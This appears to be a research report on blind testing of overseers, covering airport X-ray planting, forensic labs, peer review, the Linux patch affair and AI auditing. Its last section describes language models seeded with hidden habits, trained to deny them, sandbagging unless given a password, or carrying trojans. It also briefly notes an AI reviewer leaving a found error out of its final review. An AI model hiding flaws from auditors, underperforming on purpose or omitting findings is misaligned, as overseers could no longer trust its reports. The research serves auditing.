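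GAO's tests also included no honest applicants with complicated circumstances as controls, so the results don't show how many such people stricter checks would turn away. CMS had earlier stopped using prison records to check applicants because they produced too many false alarms. In 2026 the Trump administration removed 760,000 people from marketplace plans in an anti-fraud campaign. It has since restored some of them, and Appleby (2026) reports in *After booting 760K off ACA health plans* that not all of those removed were the "phantoms" the government had claimed.

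## Planted cases in daily work: X-ray images and laboratory samples

GAO's rounds of testing came years apart, but some overseers face planted cases every week. Software at many airports adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, and the crime laboratory in Houston, Texas, mixes made-up evidence with real evidence. The workers know that their employer plants cases, but they don't know which cases are planted.

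Standing programmes like these produce far more results than a sting. But they also give workers years to learn to recognise planted cases, and they may change the performance they measure.

### Fictitious weapons in real bags

*Threat image projection* (TIP) is software that tests the screeners who read X-ray images at airports. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains how it works. The software has a library of prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs. While a screener is working, the software picks one of these images, chooses a position and angle, and merges it with the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. It has to adjust the item's colour and brightness to suit whatever lies above or below it. The screener then clears or flags the bag like any other, and the software logs a hit or a miss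 and tells the screener the result.

Airports use threat image projection (TIP) to measure screeners' performance and keep them alert. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose detection rate falls below a set minimum must retrain and pass an image-reading test before returning to work.

Published TIP detection rates are high. Earlier studies found about 80% and 90%, and Riz à Porta and colleagues found 88% at a European airport. Undercover tests at American checkpoints had a much lower detection rate, if the leaked figure of 67 misses in 70 tests is right. But TIP tests one person looking at one image that is certain to contain the weapon. An undercover tester can hide the weapon on their body or exploit a bad procedure, so a checkpoint could do well on TIP and still let most testers through.

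TIP has little need for clean controls, because almost every real bag is harmless and a search quickly exposes a false alarm.

### Images that look fake

Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed nine screeners about what made TIP images look artificial, then asked 51 others to rate 600 images from the airport's machines. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or floated at an odd angle. Others were technically fine but showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it.

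Most of the problems occurred in images of trays holding loose items such as jackets, shoes and laptops. Screeners found 65% of the tray images unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags or suitcases. The software could avoid many of these problems by adding weapons mainly to bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues would still keep some in trays, because screeners who never saw a threat there might stop looking carefully.

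Unrealistic images are probably easier to catch, so the detection rate probably overstates how well screeners would spot a real weapon. Suppose that screeners caught all of the 34% of images that looked unrealistic. To reach 88% overall, they would have to catch 54 of the remaining 66 in every 100, or about 82%. By this rough calculation, the faults that screeners noticed could have raised the score by about six percentage points at most. Screeners may also respond to other faults without being aware of them, and a survey cannot reveal those.

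A more serious worry is that screeners will learn to spot the guns that float at strange angles in planted images, which may not make them any better at spotting real guns.

Screeners might also come to recognise particular images. At the airport in the study, the software showed each threat image an average of about 375 times in a year across all screeners. The researchers did not test whether anyone remembered an image from an earlier shift.

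These faults matter less for comparing screeners with each other, since everyone at an airport sees images from the same software. Screeners who do well on TIP also tend to do well on a separate certification test. TIP is therefore probably more useful for identifying the weakest screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

### Why people miss rare targets

Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005 with a task that imitated baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

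Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for simple shapes, road hazards and signs of cancer in mammograms. Training does not remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies showing that it also affects radiologists and TSA officers.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People who rarely find anything may get into the habit of answering "no" or answer too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention instead. They compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images. If they are right, anything that holds a screener's attention should help, and an occasional fictitious bomb might do that.

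Wolfe's team later tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped people detect rare targets. The researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, then returned to long stretches with few targets and no feedback. This is fairly close to what TIP does. But the bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that people became more willing to say "yes", not necessarily better at seeing the target.

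That may be a good trade at an airport, where a false alarm usually costs a few minutes and a bag search. In breast screening, a false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests and a great deal of worry. Planting may also be no better than simpler methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test images did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

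### How planting changes the detection rate

If TIP adds a weapon to one bag in every 50, the share of bags in which the screener sees a threat rises from almost zero to about 2%. If the prevalence effect works at airports as it does in experiments, the screener will catch a larger share of planted weapons than they would if plants were rarer. They should also catch more real weapons, as long as they can't tell the two apart.

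This is good for security but makes the detection rate harder to interpret, because the rate is measured on screeners who expect to see a threat several times a shift. They would probably do worse with the software switched off, and nobody can measure how much worse by planting more weapons.

The problem applies to other overseers too. Suppose an inspector found 20 violations last year, when nobody was planting any. This year a tester plants so many that violations become common, and the inspector catches 93% of them. Dividing 20 by 0.93 suggests there were about 22 real violations last year. But if violations were rare last year and the inspector caught only 70%, as in Wolfe's first experiment, there were about 29. Using the detection rate from a period of heavy planting therefore underestimates the number of violations in the earlier period.

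A tester could plant fewer cases to avoid this, but would then have little data. One planted case a month gives only 12 results a year. An inspector who catches nine of the 12 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

A government can avoid this problem by planting cases continuously, keeping their number constant, and measuring the inspector under the conditions this creates. The measured detection rate applies to real violations only while the planting continues, and only if the planted cases look real.

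### Laboratories that took more care with tests

Drug-testing laboratories rely more on instruments than airport screeners do, but they have also performed worse when they did not know that a sample was a test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a national study from 1977 in which laboratories received one set of samples openly and another disguised as routine work. Missed substances and false detections were both more common with the disguised samples.

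The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, found the same problem in a better-known study. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) covered 13 laboratories that served 262 methadone treatment centres. The centres sent in prepared urine samples as if they came from patients. Some contained drugs, and others were clean controls for particular drugs. Error rates varied enormously between laboratories.

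| Drug | Samples with the drug that laboratories missed | Samples without the drug that laboratories reported as positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Barbiturates** | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| **Amphetamines** | 19–100% | 0–37% |
| **Methadone** | 0–33% | 0–66% |
| **Cocaine** | 0–100% | 0–6% |
| **Codeine** | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| **Morphine** | 5–100% | 0–10% |

For cocaine, at least one laboratory caught every planted sample and at least one caught none, so a treatment centre could have learned very little about its own laboratory from an industry average. Oddly, the worst false alarm rate for methadone was higher than the worst miss rate. This may be because staff expected patients at methadone centres to have methadone in their urine, but the error rates alone aren't enough to confirm that.

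The laboratories did better on samples they knew were tests, and the researchers concluded that they took more care with those samples. The results are too old to describe laboratories today, but they are still among the best evidence that an open test can greatly overstate how well an overseer does its everyday work.

Three years later, *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) reported a trial of a testing scheme meant to help set standards for accrediting laboratories. Fifty commercial laboratories volunteered. The researchers added drugs to some samples of drug-free urine at levels typical of casual use, left others clean, and sent out both kinds openly and in disguise. Relying on volunteers probably made the industry look better than it was, since a laboratory with serious problems had little reason to take part.

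### Federal rules on blind specimens

Under US guidelines for urine drug tests of federal employees, which took effect in February 2024, each agency must send blind specimens equal to at least 3% of the employee specimens it expects to collect in a year, up to a maximum of 400. About three-quarters of the blind specimens must contain no drugs. An agency that expects to collect 10,000 employee specimens would therefore send about 300 blind ones, about 225 of them drug-free.

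The large share of clean specimens makes sense because an innocent person can lose their job over a false positive. It also lets an agency measure false positives.

A blind specimen goes to the laboratory with the same form as a real one, and the collector writes made-up initials on the seal. The collector marks it as blind only on the copy of the form for the medical review officer, the doctor who reviews the results, so the laboratory never sees the note.

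Until the end of 2017, the Department of Transportation also required larger private employers of transport workers, such as lorry drivers and pilots, to send blind specimens. Dropping this requirement left the checking of laboratories mainly to the federal certification programme, which uses inspections and proficiency tests.

### Planted evidence in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center runs perhaps the most comprehensive blind testing programme of any American crime laboratory. The center is independent of the police and replaced a laboratory whose failures had become a public scandal, as *Science, evidence, law, and justice* recounts. Its quality division, which is separate from the sections that analyse evidence, began planting cases in the toxicology section in September 2015 and later extended the programme to five other disciplines.

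Hundl and colleagues, who helped run the programme, describe how the quality division creates a planted case. It takes a name and date of birth from a fake-name website, picks a Houston address from an online map and gets a genuine case number from the police records system. For drink-driving cases, the division buys blood with a known alcohol content. For drug cases, it can use drugs that the police were about to destroy. Staff volunteers leave fingerprints on cans and tools, and the local fingerprint database lists them under false names.

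The evidence then goes through the police property room like any other. The request for analysis names a real police officer who has agreed to this. The quality division tells the officer about each test so that the officer doesn't deny knowing about the case if an analyst phones with a question.

By 2018 the laboratory aimed to plant cases equal to 5% of each section's completed work. It submitted 973 planted cases between September 2015 and December 2018, and its analysts had completed 901 by the end of that period.

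| Discipline | Planted cases completed | Cases that analysts recognised | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxicology** | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| **Seized drugs** | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| **Fingerprint comparison** | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| **Fingerprint processing** | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| **Firearms** | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| **DNA and body fluids** | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| **Phones, audio and video** | 14 | 0 | 0% |

The other 40 completed cases, all in the firearms section, were *blind verifications*, in which a second examiner repeats an analysis without seeing the first examiner's conclusions. These examiners knew they were taking part in a check. In eight cases, the two examiners disagreed at first and had to discuss the evidence before agreeing on a conclusion.

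### How analysts recognised the plants

Analysts identified 51 planted cases, or about 6% excluding blind verifications, often from small clues. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality division's staff began to write more messily or with their other hand. Several blood kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same drug sample and noticed that their results were almost identical.

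One planted crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold one. A firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another correctly decided that a case was planted because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun.

The laboratory gives a Starbucks gift card to any analyst who correctly identifies a planted case and explains how they spotted it, while a wrong guess costs the analyst $1. Without some incentive, an analyst who recognised a test could take extra care with it and keep quiet. But Hundl and colleagues say that the reward made analysts unusually alert to the programme, and looking for signs of a fake takes time away from examining the evidence.

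The 6% figure is probably a minimum, because some analysts may have suspected a sample but not been confident enough to report it, even for a gift card. Any extra care they took with those samples would make the results look better than their ordinary work. Still, the quality division learned from each discovery and could make the next planted sample more convincing.

### What "no errors" means

Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. That result depends partly on how the laboratory defined "satisfactory", and a stricter marking scheme might have counted two mistakes. In one case, an analyst copied only parts of some text messages from a phone, and the laboratory rewrote its instructions in response. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work on the packaging. They went ahead with a drug analysis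 that made the fingerprint work impossible, and the laboratory then added a third check.

The definition matters most in firearms work, where examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. An examiner can declare a match (an "identification"), rule one out (an "elimination") or call the comparison inconclusive. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) analysed 51 planted cases reported between December 2015 and June 2021. The examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations in those cases.

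But examiners gave an inconclusive answer in 225 of 558 determinations, or 40%. They correctly said that items came from the same gun 69% of the time, but correctly said that items came from different guns only 26% of the time and were inconclusive in the other 74%. The laboratory does not count an inconclusive answer as an error if it is technically sound, so an examiner who was unsure about every difficult comparison could have a perfect record.

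Neuman and colleagues defend this rule well. The laboratory deliberately included poor evidence, such as bullets from guns known to mark them badly, and an examiner who can't tell should say so. Examiners found bullets much harder than cartridge cases, giving inconclusive answers in 62% of bullet comparisons and 22% of cartridge case comparisons. But an inconclusive answer can hurt an innocent suspect, because it leaves the suspect's gun as a possible source of the bullet. Reporting the inconclusive answers alongside the errors, as Neuman and colleagues do, is more useful than publishing a single success rate.

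The blind cases also showed what examiners do when a bullet is badly damaged. Open tests in this field offer little evidence of this because they usually have a clear right answer, either identification or elimination.

Sometimes the tester was wrong. The quality division accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs although the answer sheet listed only cocaine. The division also planted a cigarette dipped in PCP, an illegal hallucinogen, with too little of the drug to detect. A less careful tester might have recorded both as analysts' errors. The lesson for other testers is to recheck the planted case before blaming the overseer for an unexpected answer.

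A perfect record leaves more uncertainty when it covers fewer cases. There were no errors in 381 toxicology cases, so the true error rate for similar cases is probably below 1%. The DNA section had completed only 16 planted cases by the end of 2018, so its record was compatible with an error rate as high as 17%.

### Staff and money

The programme's materials are fairly cheap. The figures from Hundl and colleagues add up to about $30,000 spent on supplies for planted cases in 2018, almost all of it on blood samples for toxicology. Firearms evidence cost nothing extra. The laboratory spent about $28,000 that year on open proficiency tests from outside suppliers.

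Labour is a bigger cost. Five members of the quality division worked on the programme alongside other duties, though one person did most of the work. Hundl and colleagues thought that a laboratory would need at least two full-time staff. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Public Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that in its first ten years the programme submitted 4,078 planted cases and spent roughly 5,000 hours making the evidence, or little more than an hour per case. This excludes the time spent submitting cases, tracking results and analysing the evidence.

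Analysts' time may be the largest expense of planting cases. Each planted case takes the place of a real one in the queue, so a laboratory that plants 5% extra work must either hire more analysts or make the police and courts wait longer for results.

### The programme in 2025

The Houston Forensic Science Center planted about 360 cases in 2025, slightly more than the 350 in 2024, according to its *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026). The toxicology section received 156 of the 2025 cases, and the seized drugs section received 72. The target for seized drugs had fallen from 30 a month in 2018 to six.

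The firearms section received 12 planted cases during the year but apparently finished only one. Its backlog of real cases had been growing, and three of its five experienced examiners were spending time training new ones. Planted cases have to wait in the same queue as real ones, because an analyst would soon notice if some cases always skipped it. The programme therefore produces the least information about sections when they are most overstretched, which is also when mistakes may be most likely.

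That year, planted cases also helped the DNA section confirm that its trouble with products from Qiagen, a laboratory supplier, came from a manufacturing fault. Because the laboratory knew what each planted sample contained, it could tell a bad product from an unusual piece of evidence.

The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025), which oversees the state's crime laboratories, recorded that Houston's laboratory had accidentally uploaded two planted DNA profiles to CODIS, the DNA database that police use to link people to crimes. The laboratory already tried to prevent this by comparing new profiles with an internal list of staff and purchased samples. It reported the mistake itself, and a commissioner proposed taking no further action after reviewing its explanation and corrections. A profile from a volunteer or a purchased sample could in theory have led detectives to investigate someone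 with no connection to a crime, so testers need a reliable way to remove planted cases before anyone acts on them.

### Why most laboratories still use open tests

Accredited crime laboratories must regularly test their analysts' proficiency, but the tests don't have to be blind. Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) said, when it expanded its own programme, that analysts in every American crime laboratory knew when they were taking a proficiency test. A laboratory can easily satisfy its accreditor by buying an open test from a supplier and giving it to an analyst.

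Open tests have the advantage that many laboratories can take the same one and compare their results. Houston's laboratory uses its own planted cases, so its record can't show whether it is better than a laboratory in another city. But open tests are often easy and arrive in unfamiliar packaging.

Blind tests need cooperation from outside the laboratory. Houston could not have made convincing test cases without access to police records, the property room, the local fingerprint database and evidence awaiting destruction. A laboratory on poor terms with its police force might get none of these. A government that wanted to run blind tests of AI evaluators would similarly need help from the companies whose models those evaluators assess.

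Blind testing is also harder in small laboratories. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* notes that many laboratories have no dedicated quality division. In a laboratory with three analysts, the person who makes the fake evidence may sit next to the person who examines it, and may be the only colleague qualified to check the answer.

Some of these problems would shrink if more laboratories took part, because they could share methods and perhaps make mock evidence for one another. Officials from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation visited Houston in early 2025 to learn about the programme, after allegations of data manipulation in Colorado. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* argues that accreditors should include rigorous blind testing in their programmes.

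Requiring blind tests would also change laboratories' incentives. A laboratory that chooses to run them is more likely than one that relies on open tests to find errors that defence lawyers can raise in court. Houston's record has so far helped its analysts when they testify, but the laboratory could not have known it would when it planted the first case.

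## Planted errors in journal review and the dispute over consent in Linux

Crime laboratory analysts usually answer a narrow question, such as how much alcohol a blood sample contains. Experts who review papers for scientific journals have a broader job, because a long paper can be wrong in many ways. Researchers have planted errors in medical papers to measure how many the reviewers find. In three large experiments, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

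The journals cooperated with those tests. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota ran a similar test on Linux developers without asking anyone on the project, and the university lost its right to contribute.

### Three experiments with medical journals

Before publishing a paper, a journal normally sends it out for *peer review*, in which a few outside experts comment on its flaws and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper claiming that the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

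Fiona Godlee, who later edited the *BMJ* during its fake hip test, published another experiment with Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn in 1998. They took a real paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 reviewers. According to the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*, the 221 who replied commented on a median of two weaknesses, and none found more than five.

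Godlee's team also hid the authors' names from some reviewers and required some to sign their reports. Neither change had a detectable effect on the number of weaknesses reviewers found, although those who did not know who the authors were recommended rejection less often.

One group received the paper as an ordinary submission, unaware of the experiment, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the groups who knew they were in a study. The drug-testing laboratories, by contrast, did much better on samples they knew were tests. But each group of reviewers had only about 44 respondents, too few to rule out a modest difference, and knowing about a study is not the same as knowing that someone has planted errors.

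The largest of the three experiments tested whether training improves peer review. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) added nine major and five minor errors to each of three published papers about randomised trials, which assign treatments or services by chance. They sent the papers, several months apart, to *BMJ* reviewers who had agreed to take part. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

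| Experiment | Errors planted | Reviews received | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baxt and colleagues** | 10 major, 13 minor | 203 | 34% of major errors |
| **Godlee, Gale and Martyn** | 8 weaknesses | 221 | 2 of 8 |
| **Schroter and colleagues** | 9 major, 5 minor in each of 3 papers | 418–522 per paper | 2.6 to 3.0 of 9 major errors |

### Small gains from training

Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a full day of training, gave another a self-taught course, and left a third group untrained. On the next paper, reviewers found an average of 2.96 major errors after the full-day training, 3.14 after the self-taught course, and 2.13 with no training. The trained reviewers still missed about two-thirds of the errors.

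About six months later, on the last paper, the trained reviewers' advantage was no longer statistically significant. They found slightly more errors than before, but the untrained group had improved to 2.71, perhaps because of practice or because the errors in the last paper were easier to find. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

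The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to groups. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, warned editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, particularly those concerning a study's context.

### Rejecting a paper without finding its worst flaw

Reviewers were much better at judging the papers than at listing their errors. On the second paper, 76% of the untrained group recommended rejection, although they had found only about two of the nine major errors. A reviewer who has found two serious flaws has little reason to look for a third, so the detection rate may understate how many errors these reviewers could find.

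But rejecting a paper with nine major errors is fairly easy. A reviewer with a 29% chance of spotting each error, roughly the average for the first paper, would find at least one of the nine about 95% of the time if the chances are independent. The same reviewer would miss a paper's only major error 71% of the time. A tester who wants to know whether reviewers would stop a paper with a single serious flaw should therefore plant one flaw in each paper.

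Reviewers can also correctly reject a paper without noticing a serious error. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the *BMJ* test papers noticed the biased randomisation, so up to 40% rejected them for other reasons. A researcher whose real paper was rejected for those other reasons could correct the faults the reviewers mentioned and send it to another journal with the trial still biased. Among reviewers who did not recommend rejection, fewer than 40% found the biased randomisation. Similarly, in the study by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for those who recommended acceptance.

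GAO tested only three ethics boards, while the journal experiments gave hundreds of reviewers the same document. The researchers could therefore compare reviewers fairly and see which errors most of them missed. They also graded the errors by severity, so a reviewer could not score highly by correcting trivial mistakes.

Some reviewers of the *BMJ* test papers searched the literature and discovered that the papers came from published articles. They either assumed the work must be good or realised that someone had corrupted it and looked harder for errors. Schroter and colleagues did not think this affected their conclusions, but they acknowledged that *BMJ* reviewers would not normally receive papers this bad.

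### AI reviewers

Researchers now use planted errors to test AI systems that review papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the tests between March and June 2026. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Litvak considers the exact ranking less important than the overall pattern, because the models keep improving.

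These scores are not comparable with those of the medical reviewers, who read different papers with different errors. Litvak's first errors were so easy to find that the benchmark did not separate the models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. The 71% therefore depends heavily on how hard Litvak chose to make the test.

Together, the 11 systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. If the systems' misses had been independent, the chance of even one error escaping all of them would have been under 2%. Adding reviewers helps, but much less when they tend to miss the same errors.

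GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and most did not match a planted error. Some of these may have identified real flaws in the original papers, and others may have been false alarms. Litvak did not check, so a system could have scored well partly by criticizing indiscriminately.

Other tests have produced much lower detection rates. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one planted error each and counted a success only if the AI mentioned the error among the paper's weaknesses. The best system did so in 27% of cases. Some failures resembled the Energy Star dehumidifier case, in that the system recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review.

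The instructions may explain part of the difference. *FLAWS* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with 13 papers in which GPT-4 struggled when asked to "review the paper" but did better when told to look for errors. A general request is closer to what journals ask of reviewers, so a test that asks specifically for errors may overstate everyday performance, as an open test may.

Testers also need to know that a reviewer could have found the error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted contradictions between parts of a paper, some visible only in the figures, and the researchers checked that each was detectable. Such errors are easier to mark than omissions, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a reviewer should have asked for missing information.

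### Faulty code sent to the Linux developers

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers and smartphones. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent the maintainers four patches to study whether deliberately faulty code could get through. According to the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), one of the four was actually valid, and none got past review.

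Some outside researchers complained about the study later that year, but the wider dispute began in April 2021, after people at the university sent five more patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the stable version of the kernel, took these for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. The new patches were poor, but the university and the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board said the senders had acted in good faith. Once maintainers knew the university had sent faulty code on purpose, they could no longer easily tell its honest mistakes from tests.

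Maintainers objected that the researchers had experimented on them without permission and wasted their time. One reviewer had tried to mentor a contributor who was secretly running the test. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the affair "obviously a breach of trust", though he did not consider it a huge technical problem. The researchers admitted in an apology, quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, that they had used the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission".

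The advisory board asked the researchers to disclose all the faulty patches and withdraw their paper (Slashdot, *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*). They had withdrawn it by the end of April, according to Corbet's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021).

Kernel developers also rechecked the university's past contributions. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that they judged 349 of 435 changes correct and found 39 that still needed fixing, and that later changes had already fixed another 25. More than 80 developers helped, according to the site's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University*.

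Those 64 faulty changes, about 15% of the total, may be better evidence about kernel review than the experiment was. The university says it sent them in good faith, and maintainers had accepted them. We can't calculate what share of faulty changes maintainers miss, because nobody knows how many others they had rejected. The experiment's four patches were too few to give a useful estimate of that share either.

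### Consent without advance warning

Schroter and colleagues took the most cautious approach to consent. Their reviewers volunteered and knew which papers were part of the study, and a university ethics committee approved the study. But volunteers may be unusually diligent. Fewer than half of the 1,256 reviewers the researchers considered agreed to take part, and those who quit after the first paper had found fewer major errors than those who stayed.

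A tester can avoid much of this problem by getting general consent in advance to unannounced fakes, roughly as Houston's crime laboratory does. The *Annals of Emergency Medicine* gives weaker notice, telling its reviewers every year that it may use data on their performance for research, according to *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012). Reviewers may not read the notice carefully, but those who object can stop reviewing for the journal.

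The Linux maintainers had received no such notice. In the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, one reader compared the experiment to the fake phishing e-mails that companies send to test their staff. Another replied that a senior manager approves those tests and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow them.

The first reader also pointed out that a hostile intelligence agency could have sent the same patches and would never have admitted it. That threat is a good reason to test how well maintainers catch faulty code, but it does not give every researcher permission to run a test. The researchers could have asked the project's leaders to approve a test and keep it secret from the maintainers who would review the patches. Someone might have leaked the plan, as TSA officials did in 2006, but the leaders could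 have limited that risk by telling very few people.

According to a kernel developer who commented on the report, the university maintained that the project was not research on human subjects. The developer strongly disagreed. Also commenting on the report, one of the researchers who had complained in 2020 argued that wasting people's time without their consent is enough to make such a study unethical. In this view, researchers may deceive people only in rare cases where consent would ruin an important study, and an independent committee must supervise them closely. That exception might have covered a carefully designed Linux test, but the researchers running it should not have decided that themselves.

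### Wasted work, public risk and authority

Even a harmless fake takes up an overseer's time. The *BMJ* reviewers were unpaid, but they had agreed to give their time. At Linux, the cleanup took far more work than the test, because four patches led to a review of 435. One reader of LWN thought the researchers should compensate the maintainers. Paying for the time spent on planted cases would be a sensible rule in any standing programme, although it would not have restored the trust lost at Linux.

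The risk to the public depends on who can stop a planted case after the overseer approves it. A journal editor who knows a paper is fake can keep it from being published. Nobody at Linux knew which patches were faulty, so if a maintainer had accepted one, the project would have depended on the researchers to intervene in time. The advisory board found that none of the deliberately faulty code reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. A safer test would have included someone inside the project who could block the code.

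Who authorises the deception also matters. GAO could cite a request from Congress and its own legal powers, although Coast IRB accused it of breaking the law. The *BMJ* could authorise a test of its own review process. The Minnesota researchers had neither a public mandate nor any authority over Linux, so they needed permission from someone with that authority. The advisory board later offered to help the university find an experienced developer who could vet its projects before they reached the maintainers.

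## AI models with planted flaws as tests of auditors

Researchers who study AI auditing avoid the main problems of the Linux test by building a flawed AI model themselves and giving it to auditors who have agreed to look for the flaw. This *seeded model* serves the same purpose as a dummy bomb in a suitcase.

Auditors' results have ranged from classifying every model correctly to doing worse than chance. The results depended heavily on how hard the builders tried to hide the flaw and how much access the auditors had. These were open tests, because the auditors knew that a model might be flawed.

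### How builders plant and confirm a flaw

A language model learns its behaviour from examples, so training it on new examples can change that behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model from Meta, to play a fictional AI assistant with one of 14 bad habits. In one version, the assistant always flatters the user. In others, it invents citations about AI safety, slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, or gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

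Some of the models learned their habit from 3,000 sample conversations in which the assistant displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations to keep the rest of their behaviour normal. Others learned it only from 40,000 made-up documents about tests in which the assistant had behaved that way.

The builders then have to confirm that the model has the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 situations designed to bring out its habit and had another AI model grade the replies. Every seeded model showed its habit more strongly than the original Llama did.

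A different check works for a model that hides an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. A model counted as flawed only if the password raised its score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more, which proved that it already had the ability. These builders therefore knew much more about their planted violation than GAO knew about its fictitious gel.

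Many models with planted flaws admit to them when asked. That makes them too easy as a test, because an auditor could pass by asking one question. A more capable model with a bad goal might well lie about it, so Sheshadri and colleagues gave their models a milder or a stronger form of further training against confessing. Combining 14 habits, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

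### TrojAI's 19,264 models

The US government began testing auditors on models with planted flaws years before current language models existed. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with several partners.

The planted flaw was a *trojan*, a hidden response that a model gives only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model that reads road signs correctly might misread a stop sign when someone puts a certain sticker on it. IARPA worried about trojans because agencies often get their models from outsiders and cannot see how those outsiders trained them.

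The testers had built 19,264 models for the tests by the end of the programme, about half of them with trojans, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The smallest were simple programs for spotting malicious software, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

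The auditors in TrojAI were computer programs. Research teams wrote software to detect trojans and sent it to NIST, which ran it on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet. If NIST had given the teams these models, people could have solved the hard cases by hand, and the results would have been a poor measure of the software.

Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they might have gradually tuned their software to the hidden test models. NIST therefore kept another set of models in reserve. In one round of image tests, the detectors did about as well on the reserve models as on the hidden test models, though they often did better on the models that NIST had released for practice.

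NIST had more trouble with the scoring. At first it used *cross-entropy*, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. A detector that gave a clean model a 99.9% chance of containing a trojan received a penalty of 6.9, while one that gave it a 90% chance received 2.3, although both had misclassified the model. Teams soon learned to make their detectors report less extreme probabilities. One team limited its detector to two answers, 0% and 92%, and got the best cross-entropy score in that round, even though another of its detectors was better at distinguishing clean models from those with trojans.

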